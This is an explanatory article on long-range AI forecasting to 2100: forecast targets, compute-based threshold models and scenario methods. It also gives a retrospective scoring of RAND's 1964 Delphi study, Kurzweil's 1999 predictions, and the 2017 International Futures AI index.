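# Forecasting AI to 2100: conceptual frameworks, scenario models and how they have fared

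## What a forecast of AI to 2100 is made of

Long-range AI forecasts predict how capable artificial intelligence will become over several decades, when it will reach particular milestones, and how economies and societies will change as a result. The practice is nearly as old as the field. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked a panel of experts about automation. By 2026 economists were building AI into models of growth and climate. Other forecasters have surveyed researchers, compared computers with brains, or written year-by-year scenarios. Several of these forecasts extend to 2100.

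Forecasts of AI to 2100 look very different, but they share five parts. The first is a target, which in an invented example might be a crew of robots building a house, from bare plot to running water, without human labor. The second is a driver, a quantity whose growth brings the target closer, such as the computation used to train AI models. A rule links the two, for instance that a model trained with a thousand times more computation than today's could run the crew. The starting values are the current amount of computation and its growth rate. The output might be a single year, a curve giving the probability for each year to 2100, or a written scenario.

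Operationalisation is the step of turning an idea into variables, equations and starting values. It involves a lot of judgement, and two people who agree about the technology can produce dates decades apart.

### Choosing the target

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) defines the usual targets of AI forecasts. Narrow AI does a specific task, such as playing chess or recognising images. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any cognitive task that a person can. Superintelligence far exceeds the best human brains in almost all domains. The idea of superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later replaced Good's term with "superintelligence". Writers often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, which makes their forecast dates hard to compare.

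The line between narrow and general AI is not sharp either. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes a spectrum along which tasks become vaguer and richer and the domain becomes wider. The robot builders are somewhere in the middle, since they know only one trade, but it includes reading drawings, laying pipe and working in mud. Anyone who gives a date for "general" AI has to choose a point on that spectrum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, sets the threshold at *most* economically valuable work, which is easier to reach than *any* cognitive task. It also describes an attempt by Dan Hendrycks and others to measure generality with a test battery covering ten domains of human cognition, on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5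 scored 57 percent.

Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its effects, not its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A fairly narrow system could in principle meet the definition, while a general system never used outside the laboratory would not.

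### Shown, deployed, felt

Even when an ability is well defined, the forecaster still has to decide what counts as meeting the target. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: the first system with the ability exists, people routinely use such systems, and society measurably changes.

For the robot builders, the capability stage might be reached when robots build one house that passes inspection, and the deployment stage when they build a fifth of new houses in some country. A target for social change might be that construction employment halves. Each target has its own date, but a headline about "robot builders by 2035" could refer to any of them.

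The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, Sarma and colleagues note, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. If the first robot-built house went up in 2035 and builders started buying the machines at once, a similar delay would mean the gains showed up in national statistics between 2055 and 2075. A computer scientist who forecast the first house for 2035 and an economist who forecast the productivity gains for 2065 could both be right.

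How far the precedent applies to AI is uncertain. Software can reach users over the internet in days, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Very capable systems might also help with their own deployment. These are reasons to expect shorter gaps for work done on a screen, but they apply much less where adoption requires manufacturing machines, insuring them and rewriting building codes.

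Forecasting a target at the third stage also requires a forecast of society, because the same technology has different effects in different societies. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) imagines that physicists had worked out the atomic bomb in the early 1930s. The bomb would then have arrived amid the Depression and German rearmament instead of at the end of a world war. Nobody can say what would have followed, but it would hardly have been the Cold War as it happened. A model of chips and algorithms can therefore at best give a date for the first stage. Forecasts of later stages also need to include drivers such as wages, regulation and politics.

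### Computation as a driver

Computation is the most popular driver, largely because people can count it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and the computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

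Counting FLOP alone misses part of the progress, because better algorithms get more out of the same arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes hardware price performance, the number of FLOP a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, the performance each FLOP yields. At the commonly cited rate of a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

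Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the algorithmic gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how much it grew between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. Raw training computation grew roughly 10,000-fold, and algorithmic gains of threefold a year for four years multiplied that by about 80, so effective compute grew around 800,000-fold. Including improvements made after the main training run brings the figure closer to ten million. The choice of what to include can therefore change the estimate of past growth by a factor of about ten.

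Growth in computation and growth in algorithmic efficiency may not be independent factors that can simply be multiplied. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the size of the algorithmic gain depends on the scale of training. Developers at the frontier have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those training small models have gained far less. If so, a slowdown in computation would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who extrapolates the two trends separately will be too optimistic.

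### The simplest rule: a threshold

The plainest way to link computation to a target is to assume that the target arrives once effective compute reaches some required level. If the available amount grows by the same factor every year, then after *t* years it equals the starting amount times that factor to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the requirement and solving for *t* gives:

years to target = ln(required / available) / ln(annual growth factor)

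Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot builders need a model with 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute, measured with today's algorithms, which is a thousand times the 10²⁶ available. If the available amount doubles every year, reaching 10²⁹ takes ln(1,000) / ln(2), or 6.91 / 0.69, which is about ten years. As a check, ten doublings multiply the starting amount by 1,024.

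The phrase "with today's algorithms" matters because better algorithms can enter the formula either as growth in what is available or as a fall in what the target requires. A forecaster who includes both counts the same improvement twice.

| Annual growth factor | Shortfall of 100 | Shortfall of 1,000 | Shortfall of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 48 years | 72 years | 145 years |
| 1.5 | 11 years | 17 years | 34 years |
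| 2 | 6.6 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |

In the middle column, raising growth from doubling to fivefold a year cuts the wait from ten years to about four, while growth of 10 percent a year pushes the date almost to 2100. Across a row, a requirement a thousand times higher only doubles the wait, because the formula takes the logarithm of the shortfall. Each extra factor of ten in the threshold adds 3.3 years at yearly doubling and 24 years at 10 percent growth, so a forecast that assumes slow growth depends much more on the threshold.

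Neither number is known precisely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress that run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even a single careful measurement can be quite uncertain. For one standard image-recognition test, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the computation needed for a fixed score halves every 9 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. If that were the only source of growth, closing a thousandfold shortfall would take seven and a half years at the central estimate, just over three at the fast end of the interval and 21 at the slow end.

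The threshold is even less certain, since no one knows how much computation a robot building crew needs. Sarma and colleagues warn that the same level of input does not always produce the same capability. Two models with the same FLOP may differ in their data or design, so one might fail at a task, such as plumbing, that the other can do.

### Who sets the growth rate

Every growth factor in the table is exogenous, meaning that the modeller chose it and it stays fixed. An endogenous driver is one that the model calculates from its other variables.

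In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much computation developers spend on experiments and on how much harder new ideas become to find, so a shortage of chips slows it too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts AI systems as researchers, weighted by their ability. Better AI therefore adds research effort, which improves algorithms and leads to still better AI. The two models differ on what limits progress. If experiments are the constraint, as the 2025 paper assumes, extra AI researchers cannot cause runaway progress on their own.

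A toy calculation shows how much a forecast depends on whether progress speeds up or slows down. If effective compute doubles once in the first year, and the number of doublings per year then rises by 10% annually because AI speeds up research, the thousandfold gap closes in a little over seven years, compared with ten at a constant rate. If the number of doublings instead falls by 10% a year because ideas get harder to find, the gap takes about 54 years to close. A 1,025-fold gap would never close, because the doublings add up to no more than ten. Both versions start with the same first-year growth and would be hard to tell apart from a few years of data.

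### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Such a model may produce a projection or a scenario rather than a forecast. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability, such as "a 70 percent chance of a robot-built house by 2045". A projection is a claim about what follows if certain assumptions hold, such as "ten years, if effective compute doubles annually". The distinction is standard in climate research. The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, describes projections as conditional on assumptions that may or may not come true. It defines a scenario as a plausible and internally consistent description of how the future may develop, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Other scenarios are compared with a baseline scenario, which often assumes no new policy.

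Modellers who publish scenarios often refuse to say how likely each one is, and there are decent reasons for this. One is that a handful of scenarios rarely covers everything that could happen, and *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) points out that probabilities are ill-defined in that case. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is an example. For the original 2023 version, its team crossed five uncertainties with two extremes each to make 32 combinations, removed the incoherent ones to leave 13, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. Scenarios chosen this way don't show which futures are likely. The updated scenarios also overlap, since the real future may mix several of them, so their probabilities would not have to add up to one.

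The scenarios also leave out any response by the UK government, because officials are supposed to test policies against them. The Government Office for Science argues that under deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown, more data and calculation will not produce the missing probabilities.

The practical argument on the other side is that someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how likely the bad outcomes are. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) objects that scenarios without probabilities are hard to use in risk assessment, and instead samples the uncertain inputs to see how the results spread. The threshold formula can do the same on a small scale. If the annual growth factor has a 25 percent chance of being 1.5, a 50 percent chance of being 2 and a 25 percent chance of being 5, then the chance of closing a thousandfold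 shortfall is 25 percent within about four years, 75 percent within ten, and 100 percent within about seventeen. The 100 percent holds only inside the model, which gives no weight to slower growth or to a wrong threshold.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. A detailed story about the next 75 years has a probability near zero because it is so detailed, but forecasters can assign a probability to something happening by 2060 or a quantity falling between two levels. Participants at a scenario workshop in Bangkok similarly said that it is impossible to define the likelihood of an individual scenario but possible to estimate a bounded range (IPCC, 2023).

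### Why 2100

The year 2100 comes from neighbouring fields, not from anything in AI research. Lyon, Saupe and colleagues, in *Climate change research and action must look beyond 2100*, call it "the current benchmark for projection" and consider stopping there short-sighted. Shared data reinforce the convention. The IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, which gathers model runs for the next IPCC assessment, accepts scenarios that reach 2040 but prefers 2100 or beyond. United Nations population projections also run to 2100. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that they show a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion in 2100. A model that links AI to population, output or emissions can use these existing series, which then set its end date.

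Population is one of the most predictable social quantities, since many of the people who will be alive in 2080 have already been born. Even so, the UN's estimated probability that world population will peak this century rose from around 30 percent to about 80 percent in a decade, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion*.

AI forecasts have no such anchor, and compounding widens their disagreements. Two forecasters who expect effective compute to grow by factors of 1.5 and 2 a year will differ about its level by a factor of 18 after ten years and nearly two billion by 2100. Neither trend could plausibly last that long, since yearly doubling until 2100 would multiply today's computation by about 10²². A model that runs to the end of the century therefore needs a rule for when growth slows, and that rule can matter more than careful measurement of the current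 rate.

Forecasters who disagree about a level in 2100 can still agree on whether a threshold will be crossed by then. The same two forecasters, with the same thousandfold shortfall, both expect their robot-built house before 2050, so they agree that it will exist by 2100. Anyone who doubts this has to expect very slow growth, a much higher threshold, or a missing ingredient that no amount of computation can supply.

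## Forecasts old enough to score: RAND in 1964 and Kurzweil in 1999

Most long-range AI forecasts are too recent to check. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, since without them nobody can tell whether forecasters who say "50 percent" are right about half the time. Two older sets of forecasts help a little, because enough of the predicted dates have passed to see which parts were accurate. The RAND Corporation published the first in 1964, using dates it had collected from experts by questionnaire. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil published the second in 1999, using dates he derived from the falling price of computing.

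### Four rounds of questionnaires

RAND used the Delphi method, which produces a group judgement from experts without having them meet. Respondents answer questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers, and can then revise their own. Anonymity is meant to keep famous or persuasive experts from swaying the group, and to spare people from defending an answer they no longer believe.

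For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and heard from 82, including the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. About half worked for RAND as staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each received four questionnaires roughly two months apart.

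1. The opening questionnaire asked respondents to propose developments themselves. One proposal was computing machines becoming "the most significant intelligence on earth".
2. Respondents then spread 100 percentage points over a series of periods, with "never" as an option. Someone who gave 20 points to the years before 1978 and 30 to the next eight reached 50 percent in 1986. Gordon and Helmer took this 50 percent year for each person, then found the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. For the intelligence item, the upper quartile was "never".
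3. The third questionnaire reported where the panel stood and asked for reasons. Gordon and Helmer suspected that vague wording was causing some of the disagreement, so they changed the item to a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median came out at 1995, with the middle half between 1985 and 2025.
4. The last round set minority opinions beside the majority view. It also explained that "comprehends" meant only answering questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the middle half shrank to 1984–2000.

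The last round made this forecast less accurate. Large language models could work through such a test paper by the early 2020s, a date inside the third-round range but two decades outside the final one. Across all the repeated questions, the range containing the middle half of answers shrank to about five-eighths of its original width, but closer agreement does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Some of the movement may reflect changes in who answered rather than changes of mind, because only about 15 percent of the automation panel's participants answered all four questionnaires and 42 percent answered just one.

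One respondent objected that publishing a forecast can change the outcome, so a forecaster who allows for this seems to be arguing in a circle. Gordon and Helmer answered by letting *f*(*x*) be the probability of the event once the public has heard the forecast *x*. A forecast is consistent if *f*(*x*) = *x*, and they showed that at least one such forecast exists. Suppose, for example, that optimism attracts funding, so that the chance of a translating machine by 1980 is 30 percent plus four-tenths of the figure the panel announces. If the panel announces 50 percent, the chance is then 50 percent. This removes the circularity, but forecasters may still be tempted to announce a different number to influence the outcome.

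### What the automation panel expected

Gordon and Helmer stated some medians as numbers and drew the rest as bars on a chart that lists items in date order. For an item with only a bar, the table gives the interval between the stated medians of the nearest items on either side.

| Item | Median date (middle half of answers) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic language translator with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | Rough free translation on the web from 1997, much more fluent from about 2016 |
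| Office automation that displaces a quarter of the workforce | Between 1974 and 1979 | Computers spread, but American clerical employment kept growing through the 1970s |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–1997) | Software now sets many prices, stock levels and schedules; people still do national planning |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Between 1979 and 1990 | Research systems in the 1970s, online symptom checkers in the 2000s |
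| Widespread robots for refuse, housework and sewer inspection | Between 1979 and 1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners from the 2000s; general household robots are still rare |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Early 2020s |
| Automated highways and adaptive car autopilots | Between 1990 and 2010 | Driverless taxis in some cities in the 2020s |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 (1985–2600) | Implants let some paralysed patients control a computer, without making anyone cleverer |
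| International agreements that guarantee everyone an economic minimum, paid for by automation | 2024 (2018–2100) | None |

In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short look back published by RAND, Bauman (2020) counts automated translators among the predictions that came true. That is fair if the question is whether they would exist by 2020, but the panel expected them in the 1970s, about four decades too early.

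The respondents' stated uncertainty did not allow for a miss of that size. Some panels also gave the year by which they were 90 percent confident each event would happen, and the wait until that year was typically 1.8 times the wait until the 50 percent year. At that ratio, the 90 percent year would fall between 1982 and 1991 for the translator, which was expected between 1974 and 1979, and around 2011 for the IQ machine. Both arrived later. If forecasts are well calibrated, about one event in ten should arrive after its 90 percent year, so two misses prove little by themselves, but these were the two items closest to what people now mean by AI.

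The panel did worse on social effects. Almost all its members thought unemployment from automation would be a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but the majority thought measures such as retraining would prevent severe disruption. One dissenter wrote that "there is no relation between level of technology and level of employment". That was more accurate for the rest of the century, as American employment roughly doubled between 1964 and 2000. The population panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but Bauman points out that the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

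Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something bound to happen gradually. In a later Delphi study, Firschein and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts for separate prototype and commercial dates, a distinction similar to the later one between capability and deployment.

### Computing power per thousand dollars

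The Delphi panels had no explicit driver. Each respondent privately combined trends, hunches and reading, and reported only a date. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) uses an explicit driver, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. Kurzweil plotted this number for machines going back to around 1900 and found that its growth had sped up, from doubling every three years early in the century to doubling every year by the 1990s. He expected the trend to continue, with new technologies taking over when ordinary chips reached their limits.

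Much of this came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) had already charted computing power against cost and compared it with the brain. In a 1998 article Moravec reckoned that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole of it. Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead:

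100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The two estimates differ by a factor of 200, which sounds fatal, but at one doubling a year it adds less than eight years to the wait. Anyone who accepted the growth rate could afford to be vague about the brain. (The biological anchors model of 2020 later used the brain to estimate the computation needed for training.)

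Kurzweil then attached abilities to the hardware for four dates.

| Year | Hardware | Some of the predicted abilities and effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $1,000 buys a trillion calculations per second | People dictate most text; translating telephones are in common use |
| 2019 | $4,000 buys the capacity of one human brain | People talk to computers and begin relationships with automated personalities |
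| 2029 | $1,000 buys the capacity of 1,000 brains | Machines learn on their own and claim to be conscious |
| 2099 | One cent buys a billion times the capacity of all human brains | No clear distinction remains between people and computers |

Prices are in 1999 dollars. Between the 2009 and 2019 rows, the computing power that $1,000 buys rises 5,000-fold, or about twelve doublings. Kurzweil was therefore assuming a doubling about every ten months, slightly faster than the rate he had measured.

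The weakest step in Kurzweil's argument is the one from hardware to ability. He accepted that a fast computer is not automatically an intelligent one. He expected the software to come from neural networks, programs that evolve by trial and selection, and scanning the brain and copying its methods. Unlike for hardware, he had no measured trend for any of these. In effect, he assumed that human-level software would arrive about ten years after affordable brain-scale hardware.

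The hardware fell short too. A sceptical blog post, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), compares the promised machine, which would have cost about $6,000 in 2019 money, with a version of Apple's iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations per second. The post puts the shortfall at about 1,000-fold, though the exact ratio is nearer 1,800. A graphics card is a fairer comparison, since its many small processors suit neural networks. In 2019 a $1,200 card, Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, could do around 13 trillion standard operations per second, or about 100 trillion at low precision. Five of them, costing $6,000 in total, would have cut the shortfall to about 300-fold, or 40-fold if low-precision arithmetic counts. If performance at a given price doubles every year, those gaps amount to delays of five to eight years; if it doubles every two years, the delays are twice as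 long.

### How volunteers graded Kurzweil

In 2010 Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009. He marked 115 of the 147 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, a success rate of 86 percent, and he marked three as wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked other people to score the predictions in Kurzweil's book. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had used the book as one of five case studies, alongside the 1956 Dartmouth conference and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. Kurzweil's book is unusual among the five because it has enough dated statements to score in bulk.

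Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 46 volunteers signed up with valid email addresses and 34 returned their gradings. Each volunteer received the statements in random order and, according to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, marked each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

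*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reported that graders judged more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for that year strongly wrong. Graders had earlier found his 2009 predictions roughly evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought pretty good for ten-year forecasts. Doubling the forecast period to twenty years had not given the trends time to overcome the noise.

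Part of the gap between Kurzweil's scores for himself and his graders' scores comes from loose wording. One 2019 statement concerns the growing share of employment devoted to "the employee's own learning and skill acquisition", and a reader quoted in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* could not work out what it was about. A comment on the 2009 results, in *Assessing Kurzweil*, explains that vagueness tends to count against the forecaster because a misunderstood prediction is close to a random one, and most random predictions are false. Kurzweil knows what he meant, so he avoids this problem when he grades himself.

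Compound statements add to the problem. Kurzweil wrote that most interaction with computers in 2019 would be through gestures and spoken conversation. A lenient grader could count swiping on a phone as a gesture and call the statement half true, while a strict one would require both parts and mark it false. Dan Luu, a programmer who separately graded the records of well-known futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, compared with Kurzweil's own figure of 86 percent. The gap is partly due to different sets of predictions, but a percentage is also hard to interpret without the grading rules. Neither Luu nor Armstrong's graders had a stake in the result, and both scored Kurzweil far below his own figure.

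### Late but right

Several of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 look better now than when the volunteers marked them. He expected people to begin having relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers, which was a fringe activity in 2019 but commonplace by 2026. Voice assistants in 2019 could set a timer but could not hold a conversation, as today's chatbots easily can. He also predicted wide use of massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms. Most AI now uses neural networks, although genetic algorithms remain a niche technique.

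Other predictions are still false. Displays in glasses and contact lenses have not become the main way of using a computer. No technology reproduces sight, sound and touch realistically enough for people to do almost any activity with anyone at a distance. The software predictions have fared much better than those that needed new devices on or in the body.

The credit a forecast deserves for coming true late depends on its purpose. The RAND panel would have badly misled a young interpreter choosing a career in 1964, because fluent machine translation arrived around the time that person would have retired. But someone who only wanted to know whether machines would translate fluently before 2100 would have got the right answer.

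One way to measure lateness is to divide the actual wait by the predicted wait. The translator that RAND's panel predicted took 52 years, counting to 2016, instead of 10 to 15, a ratio of between 3.5 and 5. The IQ machine took nearly 60 years instead of 26, a ratio of about 2.3. Kurzweil's conversational machines took perhaps 24 years instead of 20, a ratio of 1.2. On this measure, Kurzweil did far better than the panel on the abilities closest to AI, though he had 35 more years of computing history to draw on.

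The ratio makes all the forecasts look better than they were, however, because it leaves out predictions that have not come true. It also sets no deadline, so almost anything physically possible could eventually count as a success. A late forecast should get credit only if it comes true by a deadline fixed in advance. RAND's 90 percent years provided such deadlines, and the panel's forecasts for translation and IQ tests both missed them. Kurzweil gave no such deadline, but if he had used RAND's typical ratio of 1.8, his 2019 predictions would stay open until 2035.

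### The trend, the order and the dates

Extrapolation works best where trends are steady. Albright (2002) reports that, in a set of forecasts from 1967, judges found about 80 percent of those on computers and communication correct, but less than half of those in every other field. RAND's results fit that pattern. Its science panel expected controlled fusion power by 1986, and its space panel expected a permanent lunar base by 1984. Neither exists. The automated libraries and information retrieval that the experts expected in the same period did arrive, though later and in a different form.

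The automation panel got part of the order right, with translation before high scores on IQ tests. But it put robots that collect refuse and do housework before the IQ machine, presumably because menial work seemed to need less intelligence. In fact, computers scored well on IQ tests before robots could do those chores. Moravec had explained why in 1988, when he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform at an adult level on intelligence tests and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Kurzweil's single hardware curve could not capture this difference either, because it did not cover which tasks are hard.

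Kurzweil's dates for language abilities have held up surprisingly well, given that his hardware figures have not. Machines that learn from data and converse fluently arrived years before 2029. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second in that year, but a graphics card released in 2025 at $2,000, roughly the same sum after inflation, does about 10¹⁴ standard operations per second. The card falls short of his figure by a factor of 200,000, and by more than 10,000 even with the lowest-precision arithmetic.

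Kurzweil overestimated how fast computing would get cheaper, but he also left out how much more developers would spend on it, and for language abilities the two errors partly cancelled. He tracked what an individual could buy for $1,000, while the developers of large language models spend many millions of dollars on a single training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep one of his brain-equivalent machines busy for about 160 years.

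## An AI index inside a world model: International Futures, 2017

Kurzweil had a measured trend for hardware but none for abilities. Four researchers at the University of Denver tried to produce a trend for abilities in *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017). They divided AI into six technologies, scored each from 0 to 10, and projected the scores to 2100 inside International Futures, an existing computer model of the world's population, economy, energy and politics. Their working paper gives the scales, the starting scores and most of the rules that turn scores into dates, so a reader can check the forecast for consistency and compare each part with what has happened since.

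### A model of the whole world

Barry Hughes, a political scientist, built the first versions of International Futures in the late 1970s, originally for teaching. By 2017 it covered 186 countries and about a dozen linked systems, including population, education, health, farming, energy, infrastructure and government. It runs in one-year steps, each building on the previous year's results (Hughes 2016, *International Futures (IFs) and integrated, long-term forecasting of global transformations*). The US National Intelligence Council has used it for its long-range Global Trends reports.

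The links between systems are the main reason to have such a model. If a government spends more on schools, adults eventually have more years of education, which affects both how many children they have and how productive they are. Higher productivity enlarges the economy, and a larger economy yields more tax, some of which goes back into schools. Many of these effects meet in one equation, which the documentation of the economic sub-model, Pardee Center's *Economics*, sets out. Without two adjustment terms, it is:

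output = *A* × capital^α × labour^(1−α)

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital contributes compared with labour. *A* is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Some models assume a path for *A*. International Futures calculates much of the growth in *A* from education, health, governance, infrastructure and other variables, so productivity is largely endogenous.

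The baseline run, called the Current Path, assumes that present policies and conditions continue, with no paradigm shifts or unlikely shocks, although its trends can still change as the systems interact. Technology has no separate sub-model but appears within the others, for instance as falling energy costs or rising crop yields. Hughes lists technological advance among the model's main uncertainties. To forecast AI, Scott and colleagues had to add new variables.

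### Six scores

A composite index combines measurements of different things into a single number. The usual method is to rescale each measurement by a published formula and average the results, as the United Nations does with life expectancy, schooling and income in its Human Development Index. Scott and colleagues found no standard data on AI progress, so they collected whatever benchmarks they could and used their own judgment to turn them into a score.

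Computer vision shows how much judgement this took. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 6.7 percent in 2015. A Microsoft system reached 4.94 percent, slightly better than the human rate of 5.1 percent. Scott and colleagues gave vision a 3, although a formula based on that test would have put it near the top of the scale. They scored it low because researchers could still make a system mistake a lion for a library by changing an image in ways that people barely notice. The low score was sensible, but nobody could tell from the evidence why it should be 3 rather than 2 or 4.

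| Technology | Score in 2015 | What a 10 means | When it gets to 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 | Learns almost any task as well as a person, from far less data | No date stated |
| Computer vision | 3 | Sees as well as a person and is not easily fooled | About 2040 |
| Natural language processing | 2 | Transcribes and translates with about 95 percent accuracy; holds complex conversations on unfamiliar topics | About 2050 |
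| Internet of Things | 2 | Smart homes and cities are the norm in major developed urban areas; privacy concerns are settled | About 2038 |
| Robotics | 1 or 2 | Does a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, perhaps any general task, as well as a person | About 2050 |
| Reasoning, planning and decision-making | 1 | Matches people in reasoning, planning, language and vision, with a sense of purpose | Towards the end of the century |

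Robotics has two starting scores because the paper lists it as 1 in the summary table and the text, but as 2 in the heading above that text.

Five of the scores measure what machines can do. The score for the Internet of Things (physical objects that collect and exchange data over a network) also measures deployment and politics, because a 10 requires cities to install sensors in their roads and governments to settle disputes about privacy. This score could stay at 4 even if a laboratory built a machine that matched people at every mental task.

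The variable AITASK holds these scores, and AITASKGR holds the annual growth rate of each score. Scott and colleagues estimated the growth rates, which they do not list, from benchmark results, the difficulty of each technology, investment and the amount of published research. They made growth slow as a score approaches 10.

### From scores to a machine IQ

General AI arrives in the model when reasoning reaches 5 and the other five technologies reach 10. The date therefore depends only on the last technology to reach its threshold, and excellent language skills cannot make up for poor robotics. The test battery by Hendrycks and others instead weights its ten domains equally and adds up the scores, so a gain in any domain raises the total.

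Once general AI exists, a third variable, AIMACHIQ, represents its level as a machine IQ. It starts at about 60, a very low score for a person. It then rises with the reasoning score and levels off towards 200 as that score approaches 10. Scott and colleagues count anything between 180 and 200 as superintelligence.

IQ is a poor unit for this purpose because it ranks people against each other, so "twice the IQ" does not mean twice the ability. The average is 100 and one standard deviation is usually 15 points, so about one person in 20 million should score 180 or more, and fewer than one in 70 billion should score over 200. With only about 8 billion people alive, there is no population against which to define higher scores. The scale also fits badly with the idea of superintelligence as far beyond any human mind, because one of the paper's footnotes mentions a living person with a recorded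 IQ of 228, which is above the model's normal maximum for superintelligent machines.

Users can change the forecast with two multipliers, one for the growth of the six scores and one for the growth of machine IQ. Each can speed up or slow down progress by up to 1,000 percent.

### The drivers that stayed outside

Before building the index, Scott and colleagues surveyed five drivers of AI: hardware, software, cloud computing, investment and internet access. One study they cite found that computing performance had improved by an average of 55 percent a year since 1940, though the number of transistors per chip was levelling off. Private funding for AI companies had risen from $589 million in 2012 to over $5 billion in 2016. Cisco expected cloud traffic to grow by 30 percent a year until 2020. About 53 percent of the world's people still did not use the internet regularly.

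These quantities affect the index only so far as the authors considered them when they chose the growth rates, because no equation links them to it. To find out what would happen if chips stopped getting cheaper in 2030, a user has to guess how much more slowly each technology would advance, which is the hard part of the question, and enter the guess as a multiplier. The model then works out the new dates.

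International Futures already contained two suitable inputs, broadband access from its infrastructure sub-model and research and development spending from its government accounts. Linking either to the growth rates would have been crude, but it would have let the AI forecast respond to the rest of the simulated world.

Scott and colleagues say the index also has no forward linkages, meaning connections from the AI variables to the other sub-models. In the 2017 version, the economy, employment and energy use of 2100 are the same whether superintelligence arrives in the 2050s or not at all. They expect general AI to attract more investment and so speed up further progress, but the model has no equation for that feedback.

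### Were the links ever built?

The paper proposes using elasticities to add links for productivity, labour and international trade. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 percent. For example, if productivity had an elasticity of 0.1 (an invented value) with respect to the machine-learning score, doubling the score would raise productivity by about 7 percent.

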